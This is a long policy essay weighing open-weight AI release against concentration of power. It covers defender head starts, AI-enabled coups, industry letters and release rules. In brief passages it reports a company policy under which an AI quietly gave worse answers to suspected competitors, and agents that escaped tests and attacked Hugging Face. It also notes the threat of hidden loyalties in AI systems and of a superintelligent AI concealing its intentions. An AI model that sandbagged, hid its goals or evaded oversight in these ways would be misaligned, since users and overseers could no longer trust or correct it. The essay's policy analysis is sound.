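The makers of widely used software gain the most from a delay like the one that followed Mythos Preview, because a single fix can protect all their users. If the delay persists, defenders get a similar head start with each new generation of models, though they must repeat the work each time.

Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much a head start depends on speed. If defenders put protection in place at a yearly rate *μ*, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and publication comes after *T* years, then:

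chance that defenders are ready first = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*T*))

By Commey's numbers, selected defenders need about five months on average to get ready. A five-month delay gives them a 55% chance of being ready before attackers have the capability, while a two-week delay like Z.AI's gives them a 9% chance. A hospital that needs two years on average would have a 16% chance with a five-month delay. It may also be worse off for a while, because attackers can learn from published fixes that it has not yet installed.

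In biology, five months is less than half the time it took to authorise the first covid-19 vaccines, and defenders would not know which germ to prepare for. They could still use the time to improve air filtration or the screening of DNA orders. Delay has some value even if they do nothing, because it postpones the danger. On Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year, withholding a sufficiently dangerous model for five months would avert about 42,000 if nobody else published one in the meantime. Small hospitals and independent researchers who had no other way to use such a model would go without it during that time.

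## Does restricting access create a danger of its own?

A developer that keeps a model from the public still has it, and the developer's government may have it too. If a lone attacker could cause mass harm with that model, a ruler or a large company could presumably cause more, because they also have money, staff and far more computers. Withholding AI might therefore replace many weak potential abusers with a few strong ones.

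Some people who are cautious about open release also worry that restricting access could concentrate power. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, *Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?*, which cited Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy institute. Seger sees preventing a mass concentration of power, and treating AI as a public good, as the clearest argument for open models. Seger also led the 2023 paper that ranked democratic control above wider access.

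### Howard's argument

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restricting access creates a danger of its own (Howard, 2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and possibly licences for their developers.

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that people will never do harm with it.
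2. Regulators who want such a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window.
3. People who hold the full model can do far more than people who use the service. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better model, so their lead grows.
4. Anyone who wants wealth or power then needs a full model. Rich organisations can train one, and criminals can steal one. Ambitious people can seek positions at the companies that own the models or in the departments that regulate them.
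5. The rules therefore keep the best AI from ordinary people but not from the rich and the ruthless, who could become more powerful than any state.
6. Historically, such large differences in power have led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, and to secure sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA. He used the term "Dislightenment" for a retreat from the Enlightenment, whose thinkers took the risk of giving ordinary people education and the vote.

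Steps 4 and 5 are the most vulnerable. If weights leak as easily as Howard says, the few can't keep their advantage for long, and if weights don't leak, restriction keeps them from would-be mass killers. Howard can answer that weights leak to some people and not to others, much as in Commey's model of who waits longest, but then the danger depends on how long the public waits. For hacking ability, the wait has recently been some months, which is a real disadvantage but hardly a permanent division into what Howard calls "haves" and "have-nots".

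The argument also assumes that AI becomes extremely powerful, as Howard acknowledges. He thinks licensing would be a tolerable mistake if progress stalled. But an AI that can make a company stronger than a state can probably also greatly help an amateur who wants to kill people. Howard replies that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use open models to create and protect. He is right about most people, but their good intentions don't guarantee a defence in time, especially against a pandemic.

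Leading AI models have become more expensive to build since 2023, when Howard thought training one cost around $100 million, which even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) puts the full cost in the billions. He adds that universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems, although these systems grew out of the universities' own research. So the field has become concentrated without the licensing regime Howard feared. This makes his worry about concentration more pressing, but it also means that defeating licensing would not be enough to remove it.

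### Yeomen and serfs

The blogger Scott Alexander says he is neutral about open weights, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, he suggests that if AI becomes essential to the economy, they could be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A yeoman farmed his own land, much as someone who downloads a model has their own copy, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms.

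A small example came in June 2026, when Anthropic reversed a policy that let its AI quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers had objected to a model that changed its behaviour without telling anyone. Konwinski thought the main problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make, and wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system." Howard, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026), complained that Anthropic was using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He argued that a leading company that really wanted to slow AI down would do the reverse.

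Nobody is known to have suffered serious harm, and the reversal shows that public criticism can restrain a company that controls access. But critics could object only because they knew about the policy. A user who gets a slightly worse answer cannot easily tell that the company intended it.

### Many weak abusers or a few strong ones

The same formula covers both dangers:

expected deaths per year = number of actors × yearly chance that each abuses the AI × deaths per abuse

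In the earlier invented example, where 1 in 100 people could cause mass death, there were 0.08 successful attacks a year on average. At a million deaths each, that is 80,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose instead that only ten organisations have the AI, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of using it in a way that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is then slightly higher, at 100,000 deaths a year. With these numbers, each organisation is about 100 million times as likely as an average member of the public to cause mass death.

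These numbers are also invented, but such a gap isn't absurd. Very few members of the public have both the wish and the means to kill on a large scale. A government already has the means, and people who crave power tend to seek offices that offer it.

| | Model that anyone can download | Model that only a few hold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Potentially millions | A few companies and governments |
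| Chance that each abuses it | Extremely small | Much larger |
| Scale of damage | Usually small, with a remote chance of a pandemic | Repression or killing across a whole country, perhaps several |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the weights, but society can recover from most attacks | The owner can withdraw the model, but citizens may be unable to remove a regime that relies on it |
| Who can intervene | Police, software makers and health agencies | Courts, voters, staff and rival powers, unless the abuser controls them |

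Governments have misused concentrated power to kill on a large scale. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *20th Century Democide* that governments killed 262 million people between 1900 and 1999 through genocide and mass murder, which he called *democide*. Many historians consider his figures too high. The total also depends on some debatable choices, since Rummel first arrived at 174 million, then added 38 million for the famine under Mao and 50 million for colonial rule. But even if the true figure were only a quarter as large, governments would have killed about 650,000 people a year.

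Non-state attackers have a much less deadly record than states, at least with germs. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. But a median is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, which would account for most of the expected deaths. The record also can't show what individuals would do with the power to kill millions, because they have never had it, whereas states have had it for a long time.

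Greenblatt estimates that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model would cause 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping it well guarded. Restriction would lose that advantage if it increased killing by governments by just 4% of Rummel's twentieth-century average, or 15% of the lower figure. Nobody knows whether restriction would have any such effect. Governments carried out most of the killings Rummel counted with guns and hunger, so his figure measures the danger of unchecked political power rather than of exclusive technology.

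Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI might make unchecked power easier to get by replacing those people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI that surpasses human experts to seize power. It identifies three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and weapons design. In Forethought's summary of the work, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warn that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

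### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei, whose company withheld Mythos, also considers concentrated misuse the greater threat. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, wrote that people should probably worry "substantially more" about the use of AI to seize power than about destruction by individuals and small groups. He listed the actors who worried him in order of severity:

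1. the Chinese Communist Party;
2. democracies that are competitive in AI;
3. other undemocratic countries with large data centres;
4. AI companies.

He admitted that the last was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He also doubted that a balance of power between states would protect their citizens, since each government could still use its AI to repress its own people.

In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei called it "irrelevant" whether an authoritarian government's models are open. The most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army and security ministry. If so, neither publishing American models nor banning Chinese open-weight ones would remove the threat. Amodei would instead deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models. Both measures would also hold back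 Anthropic's competitors. That is a reason to look for support from people without that interest, but it doesn't make him wrong about secret models.

His point is weaker for the third group on his list. These governments have computers but mostly can't build leading models, and Amodei fears they might seize foreign-owned data centres and the AI running there. They don't need to seize a model that anyone can download. Open release could therefore strengthen some of the people who already have too much power, for example by giving a minor dictatorship a better surveillance system than it could build or buy.

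### Can citizens use downloaded weights against larger powers?

For dissidents, the main benefit of open weights is privacy. Alex Gladstein trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she uses a hosted model, its owner may have to hand her questions to the authorities, or a spy may steal them. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need.

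Privacy is valuable, but it doesn't give a citizens' group power on the scale of a government or a large company. A group with the 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3 could run one installation, while a company with 640,000 chips could run 10,000 and would probably have a newer model too. One installation is plenty for checking an official claim, preparing a court case or finding the flaw that the police use to break into journalists' phones. But in a contest between drone fleets or propaganda campaigns, the side with 10,000 installations would usually win.

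Alexander also notes that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory can. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the related point that claims about openness often overlook how concentrated the industry is. Openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a system, but it doesn't supply the computing power, data and labour behind it. Konwinski, who rejects "openness at all costs", wants to supply some of these through a public research commons with its own large computers. This would address the shortage of computing power more directly than releasing more weights, although Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the richest companies' budgets.

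Open weights probably give the most power to universities, newspapers, small countries and rival companies, which can afford a powerful computer but can't afford to develop a leading model. They are also best placed to expose or compete with a gatekeeper. The July industry letter, which Microsoft also published, makes this case, warning that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

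### Can other checks restrain the gatekeepers?

Chatham House, the London research institute, has claimed that concentration of power "can only be mitigated" by decentralising and democratising access to AI. That is too strong, because societies have other ways to restrain powerful organisations. Rummel found in *Death by Government* that democracies commit less democide than other governments, which suggests that elections and courts save lives. The colonial deaths qualify this, since some of the colonial powers were democracies at home, and elections do less to protect people who cannot vote in them.

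Voters can replace a government every few years but not a company's directors, and an AI-assisted coup might be over before the next election. Courts can act faster, but only if officials obey them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A hosted service could provide that access, which would give people in court much of the benefit claimed for open release without publishing any weights.

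Davidson and colleagues recommend audits that look for secret loyalties in a company's models and check how its own staff use the strongest ones, but they also describe secret loyalties as hard to detect. Open weights would let many more people search for them, though a company could give several independent auditors the same access under supervision. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company could disable or corrupt them all. Competition also protects customers, because they can leave a company that treats them badly. It gives little protection against the state if every provider has to obey the same government, as Anthropic had to when officials cut off its foreign users in June.

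All these checks work best in countries that already have free courts, a free press and more than one AI company. There, citizens could probably limit gatekeepers quite well without every model's weights, as long as they set up the audits and legal limits before they need them. A dissident under a dictatorship has none of these protections, so open weights matter most to her. But her government can download the same model and run it on far more computers. Alexander writes that the ways to remain free yeomen without open weights are "fewer and harder", which seems right but still implies that some exist.

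### When the two dangers conflict

Restrictions that protect people from lone attackers can put them at risk from gatekeepers if they give someone new control over everyone else. The records of users' questions that help a company spot a terrorist could also help a government find a dissident. Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance is the extreme case. A licence that only the largest companies can afford similarly concentrates control in those companies. Open release reduces the danger from gatekeepers but increases the danger from lone attackers.

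Some measures reduce both dangers. Strong security around unreleased weights hinders terrorists, foreign spies and disloyal employees. Mandatory testing helps with both dangers if it covers models that a company uses only internally. Software without known kinds of flaw protects journalists' phones from the secret police and hospitals from thieves. Clean indoor air slows the spread of an engineered germ, whoever released it. Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers is narrower, but it makes misuse harder without giving anyone control over who may use AI.

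The conflict also varies with the ability being restricted. Skill at finding software flaws helps people defend themselves against a government that spies on them, so keeping it from the public does political as well as practical harm. But citizens could not use a pandemic virus to restrain a tyrant without killing one another, so they would lose almost no protection against abuse of power if nobody published a model that could help make one.

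## Where do advocates of open AI draw the line?

Most supporters of open models accept, at least in principle, that a developer could be justified in withholding a model. They disagree about what would justify it and who should decide, and some of the companies involved have changed their positions since 2024.

### Punishing harmful use

Under the most permissive rule, developers may publish any model they like, and governments punish people who use AI to do harm, as they would with any other tool. Jeremy Howard came close to this position in 2023, although he also wanted to secure equipment such as DNA printers. In November of that year, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate AI products rather than the models underneath them.

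Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, leans the same way. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He was more afraid that a handful of American and Chinese companies would filter everything people read. He supports Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared open model without handing over their data.

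LeCun accepts some limits. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models that month, he said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He seems to mean good engineering by "safety". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the attack on Hugging Face was "totally preventable", because OpenAI's agents did what OpenAI had asked and its test environment was badly designed.

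Better test environments would help with accidents like that one, but they would not stop someone who downloads a model to hurt people. LeCun's doubts about what AI can do are less reassuring for hacking than for biology. In the UN speech, he said that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer works. A computer can also check whether a software exploit works, while an answer in biology has to be tested in a laboratory.

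Punishment can deter a thief who wants to enjoy the money, but Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of people who would act even at great cost to themselves. A rule that relies on punishment is therefore much better suited to preventing fraud and ransom than mass killing.

### Hugging Face's line

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks that keeping models from the public creates the danger. He told Turing Post in May 2026 that the risk goes up when a few people have powerful capabilities and defenders do not. He worried most about a powerful model that leaks, or that only someone with bad intentions has. In September he made a similar argument to the UN Security Council. According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), he also called for a duty to publish the activity logs of AI agents that escape from tests. He would therefore require developers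 to disclose information after an accident without restricting what they may publish.

His company does restrict some models. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for attacks. It did not explain why it removed that model but left up others with similar descriptions.

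The policy depends on what a model is intended for. People who remove safeguards argue that an altered model merely responds to every request, including some from researchers and defenders. This is true, but it lets a maker evade the policy by deleting one line of advertising and uploading the same weights.

### The letter of July 2026

Many more organisations share the position of the industry letter, dated 24 July. The version NVIDIA published had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, IBM, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was not among them, and published its reply three days after the letter.

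The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control over the weights. But it opposes prohibition and calls on policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It calls for protections that address "real and demonstrated harms" and do not assume that closed systems are safer. It does not name any capability that a developer should keep closed.

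The word "premature" implies that a restriction could at some point be timely, but the letter doesn't say when. "Demonstrated" is also ambiguous. If it means that someone has already suffered the harm, governments must wait for victims before they act, and by then people will have copies of the model that caused the harm. If a convincing test before release also counts, the signatories are much closer to Anthropic's position than the argument in July suggested. A company could sign with either meaning in mind, which may be one reason so many did.

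Also in July, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, then one of the best open-weight models, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result the test measures, while the most capable hosted models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A signatory could reasonably have thought at the time that a restriction on hacking ability would be premature. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five weeks later, and when Japan's institute ran the same test, the model ran code of its own choosing on eight tasks.

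People also disagree about what an incident demonstrates. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, concluded from the Hugging Face breach that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Axios presented the same breach as a live test of Dario Amodei's warning that open models are hard to control, although the attacking models belonged to OpenAI and nobody could download them. If an attack by closed models can count as evidence both for and against open ones, a rule that waits for demonstrated harm will need someone with the authority to decide what has been demonstrated.

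### Tests before release

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all proposed to judge a model by what it can do in tests. They differ over who should run the tests and how bad the results should be to stop a release.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after testing a deliberately altered version against the company's "High" threshold and comparing that version with existing open-weight models. The rule for release is fairly clear, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

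Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It set two limits:

- Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if it could not reduce the danger.
- Meta would develop but not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe without being enough to cause one, until safeguards had lowered the risk.

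The word "uniquely" weakens the first limit. If another company has already published a model that would enable the same attack, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. Each developer could then use the previous release to argue that its own does not count, and the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned about would add up.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biology and misaligned behaviour (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought the tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and did not want to assume so in advance. He also saw no security benefit in stopping American businesses from using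 Chinese open models, because law-abiding American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay on open weights, found the phrase about dangerous capabilities ambiguous. He noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and thought Anthropic was leaving readers to draw the obvious conclusion. This is a little unfair, since Amodei did say how he would identify dangerous models. But the statement doesn't specify which test results would rule out publication, or whether a developer could publish a failed model after changing it. A testing requirement restricts very little until somebody settles those points. Amodei also conceded that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

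The two American companies have backed different versions of such a rule. In July, OpenAI endorsed a safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version, which required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the results, and penalties for companies that did not comply. Repeated tests suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, for which the test before release matters most.

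### A delay with a fixed end

Z.AI chose to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, but not to withhold them. Axios reports the company as saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". Accounts differ on who had access during the delay. Axios describes access for security partners only, whereas *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.AI's subscriptions and API, with the weights still to come. If paying customers could already use the model, the delay postponed little besides private, unmonitored use.

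With a delay, everybody eventually gets the model, including hospitals that no company would have chosen as partners. Outsiders can also check whether the developer keeps its commitment. But setting the release date before testing has finished makes it awkward to act on the results. Z.AI meant to use the time to strengthen its safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues say the published model lacks meaningful ones.

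Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was also partly a delay. Fasano and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders before attackers got similar models, and five months later they wrote that those models had arrived. The two companies agreed that defenders should get access first, but disagreed about how long defenders needed and whether the public should ever have the weights.

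Moonshot instead tried to reduce the dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published anything. The Chinese government has allowed all these releases, although it was apparently considering export restrictions in July.

### Waiting for the first serious incident

Alexander's August essay makes the most careful case for doing nothing yet. He opposes spending effort on a ban now, even though he does not expect open weights to last and would be shocked if they did not lead to at least a small disaster.

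He suggests that after the September 11 attacks and covid-19, governments that had refused to pay for preparation were eager to react, and perhaps overreacted. He argues that people who want to prevent a disaster have limited influence, so they should demand action in advance only where the first warning would come too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking is not, because if open models cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will panic and ban them long before the internet collapses.

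Alexander finds biological attacks more frightening, but applies the same reasoning. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean an anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one. Two deaths would be enough to make the government act. Until then, the public keeps the benefits of open models, and supporters of open models get a fair chance to show that defenders can cope.

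He concedes a serious objection. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the point where AI doubles their effectiveness and the point where it multiplies it by a thousand. The public would then get no small warning before a very large attack. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine further doublings. If each takes two months, the interval lasts 18 months, and then:

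chance of no warning attack = e^(−attempts per year × 1.5)

If there is one attempt every three years on average, there is a 61% chance that the interval passes without any, but with two attempts a year the chance is only 5%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, so his argument relies on the higher rate. He adds that hacking alone may be enough to make governments act. This assumes that governments would respond to a wave of hacking by restricting models that help with biology, when they might just order companies to update their software faster.

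The argument also depends on AI capabilities improving steadily. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as the model it replaced two months earlier, so capabilities can jump too far in a single release for a small attack to come first as a warning. Somebody also has to recognise the warning, and a mailing that killed two people might look like any other crime, with no sign that the killer had used AI.

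A ban after a real incident would stop later releases in countries that enforced it, but every earlier model would stay in circulation. This is tolerable on Alexander's assumptions, because those models would be only slightly dangerous, though he ends by apologizing in case the policy destroys the world. If progress came in jumps, the earlier models might be more dangerous.

Nathan Lambert, who is much more enthusiastic about open models, has also hinted at what would change his mind. In his October reassessment, he distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people secure and "public infrastructure" going down. The second is more specific than anything in the industry letter, and anyone could tell whether it had happened, though Lambert did not propose it as a formal trigger for restrictions.

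### How Meta and OpenAI moved

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter of July 2024. He argued that a model's potential for harm should be judged by whether it helps people more than information they could quickly find through a search engine. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off small attackers. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

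The change was smaller than it sounds, because Zuckerberg had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed in kind and release seemed irresponsible. By 2025 his emphasis had changed, and perhaps also how close he thought that point was. His search-engine baseline had also quickly become outdated. It suits a chatbot that repeats facts, but not a model that can spend 12 hours building an attack on a browser.

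By 2026 other companies had taken over Meta's leading role. CFA Institute (2026) quotes LeCun as saying in January that Meta had "lost ground" over the previous year, although it was still releasing models with open weights. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes Llama, the model family that made Meta's name in the field, as fading. Meta nevertheless signed the July letter. A company can oppose legal restrictions and still choose to publish less, so Meta's signature is little evidence of which of its own models it will release.

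OpenAI's public position on open-weight models shifted back and forth within a month. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson called openness part of "democratizing access", by which the company seems to mean wide use rather than a public share in decisions. The spokesperson wanted openness to operate within a national framework for evaluating models and managing risks, but the company had not explained how that would work. OpenAI then signed the letter. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the most advanced models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

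Someone can expect more attacks and still think, without contradiction, that restrictions would do more harm. But OpenAI has not said publicly which abilities would justify restrictions, and Brockman's warning would have been more useful if he had named them. OpenAI presumably had some idea of when restrictions would be timely, since it believed a release would make the world significantly more dangerous and had just signed a letter against premature restrictions.

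Alexander, by contrast, has become more relaxed about open AI. Around 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with an open model could build its successor. He changed his view once it was clear that this would take vast computing power.

### Who profits from which rule?

Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, and free alternatives put pressure on their prices. Sacks and other critics warn of *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape safety rules so competitors cannot meet them. Anthropic's proposal is open to this suspicion because a developer that can monitor its users has more ways to make a capable model pass a safety test.

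Advocates of open AI have as much at stake as their opponents. Every additional model creates demand for NVIDIA's chips, and Shepard (2026) notes that open weights could raise chip sales by spreading AI around the world. NVIDIA has also bought Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so Meta lost less by giving them away than a rival would. Z.AI's free downloads advertise its coding service, which costs between $18 and $168 a month. LeCun has a reason to play down what language models can do, because his new company, AMI Labs, is built on the idea that another kind of AI will replace them.

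Delangue accepts that companies keep models closed for business reasons, and objects only when they say the reason is safety. He told Turing Post that a few days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, companies connected with the project were emailing Hugging Face to sell it commercial agreements. That shows fear can be good for business, but not that the fear was insincere, and Delangue granted that some people who want restrictions believe in them. Commercial interests also don't explain everyone's position. Google and OpenAI signed a letter that favours their competitors, though they gave up little by signing, since the letter named no model that anyone had to publish.

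The table sets out each holder's rule. In most rows, the people who might suffer from a release have no part in the decision.

| Holder | Rule | What would trigger restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard; Mensch in 2023 | Regulate uses and products, not models | Harmful use | Courts and regulators |
| LeCun | Spread knowledge, engineer systems safely | Nothing specific | Mostly developers |
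| Hugging Face | Share models unless designed for attack | A harmful purpose | Hugging Face |
| Signatories of the July letter, including Mistral | No "premature" restrictions | "Demonstrated" harm, undefined | Policymakers |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Test a deliberately dangerous version | Ability at the "High" level | OpenAI |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Assess help towards a catastrophe | Significant help that safeguards can't reduce | Meta |
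| Anthropic | Test all highly capable models | "Dangerous capabilities", no threshold given | A mandatory testing system |
| Z.AI | Give defenders a short head start | Strong hacking ability, for two weeks | Z.AI |
| Alexander | Wait | The first serious incident | Governments |

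## Can benign tools be separated from dangerous capabilities?

Most rules for releasing AI depend on distinguishing tools that people should have from capabilities that could do too much harm. The argument for democratizing AI does not obviously support this distinction. If access to AI is good because capability empowers people, then access to the capability to break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus is good for the same reason. Making an exception for destructive capabilities means accepting that access is not good in itself and that somebody has to decide what the exceptions are.

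Critics of open release have a similar problem. If danger alone justified withholding a capability, it would justify withholding chemistry textbooks. Both sides therefore need to explain how dangerous a capability must be to justify withholding it.

### A presumption that harm can defeat

Advocates can reply that they meant only a presumption in favour of access, which enough evidence of harm can defeat. Many respectable principles allow such exceptions. Freedom of movement, for example, is still a coherent idea even though a government may quarantine someone who has a deadly infection. If the aim of access is to give people more control over their own lives, that aim may even explain the exception, because a capability that lets one person kill thousands works against it.

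This reply succeeds, but it means the slogan "democratizing AI" can't settle whether a company should publish a particular model, because someone still has to weigh the evidence about that model.

The reply also doesn't settle who has to prove what, and when. A censor normally has to show that a book is harmful, while a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so later evidence comes too late to keep the model private. Tests before release must therefore be able to overturn any presumption in favor of release.

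### Vague boundaries

Disagreement about intermediate cases doesn't show that there is no boundary between benign and dangerous AI. Some cases are clear, such as a spelling checker at the harmless end and a system that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus at the dangerous end. Prescription rules work reasonably well even though nobody can say exactly how risky a medicine must be before it should require a prescription.

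But a law needs something to measure, and the measure can miss capable models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which the governor vetoed that September. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released the same month. The model almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They would rather regulate the large companies that develop AI than particular models. That avoids the measurement problem, but a regulator would still have to decide which weights such a company may publish.

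A pharmacist can sell aspirin and keep the morphine locked away, but an AI developer publishes a model's abilities together in one set of weights. Some researchers therefore distinguish between kinds of request. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests for hacking ability, separates analysing a security problem, demonstrating that a flaw is real, and building a working attack. It checks whether a model helps with legitimate work and refuses misuse. A company can enforce these distinctions on its own service, but people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

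### Speech and weapons

Societies usually protect information more strongly than weapons, and model weights are information. Howard describes models as mathematical functions that only turn some numbers into others. He also objects to the word "proliferation", which people associate with nuclear weapons. He notes that people call copying ordinary software "installing" or "sharing".

One reason to protect speech is that a bad argument does harm mainly by persuading people, and people can reject it or publish replies. Another is that governments tend to suppress criticism of themselves when they can. These reasons apply strongly to a model that explains history or helps someone write a pamphlet, but much less to GLM-5.3 breaking into a web browser, because the attack works without persuading anyone.

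Instructions for a weapon fall somewhere in between. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The episode shows that even a country with strong protection for the press may try to suppress technical information, and may not succeed for long.

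The concern about censorship also applies to methods for making models safer. *Position* (2026), which accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit", points out that a developer can filter out any information it doesn't want a model to learn. The same method that removes virology could be used to remove the history of a massacre. This is a reason to let outsiders inspect the list of forbidden subjects, but not to put weapons knowledge in every model.

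### Punishing use

The most popular way around the dilemma is to regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no special rules for making them. Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and worried that rules on development would favour large companies. His examples are crimes such as fraud and sharing intimate images without consent.

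Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more technical reason in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that a model lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. If someone asks for a polite email from a bank, the model has no way to check whether that person works there. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore place defenses where attackers use the results, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

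They are right about the email, but some requests can be judged with much less context. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help making a virus more contagious, and most of them work in institutions that can vouch for them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

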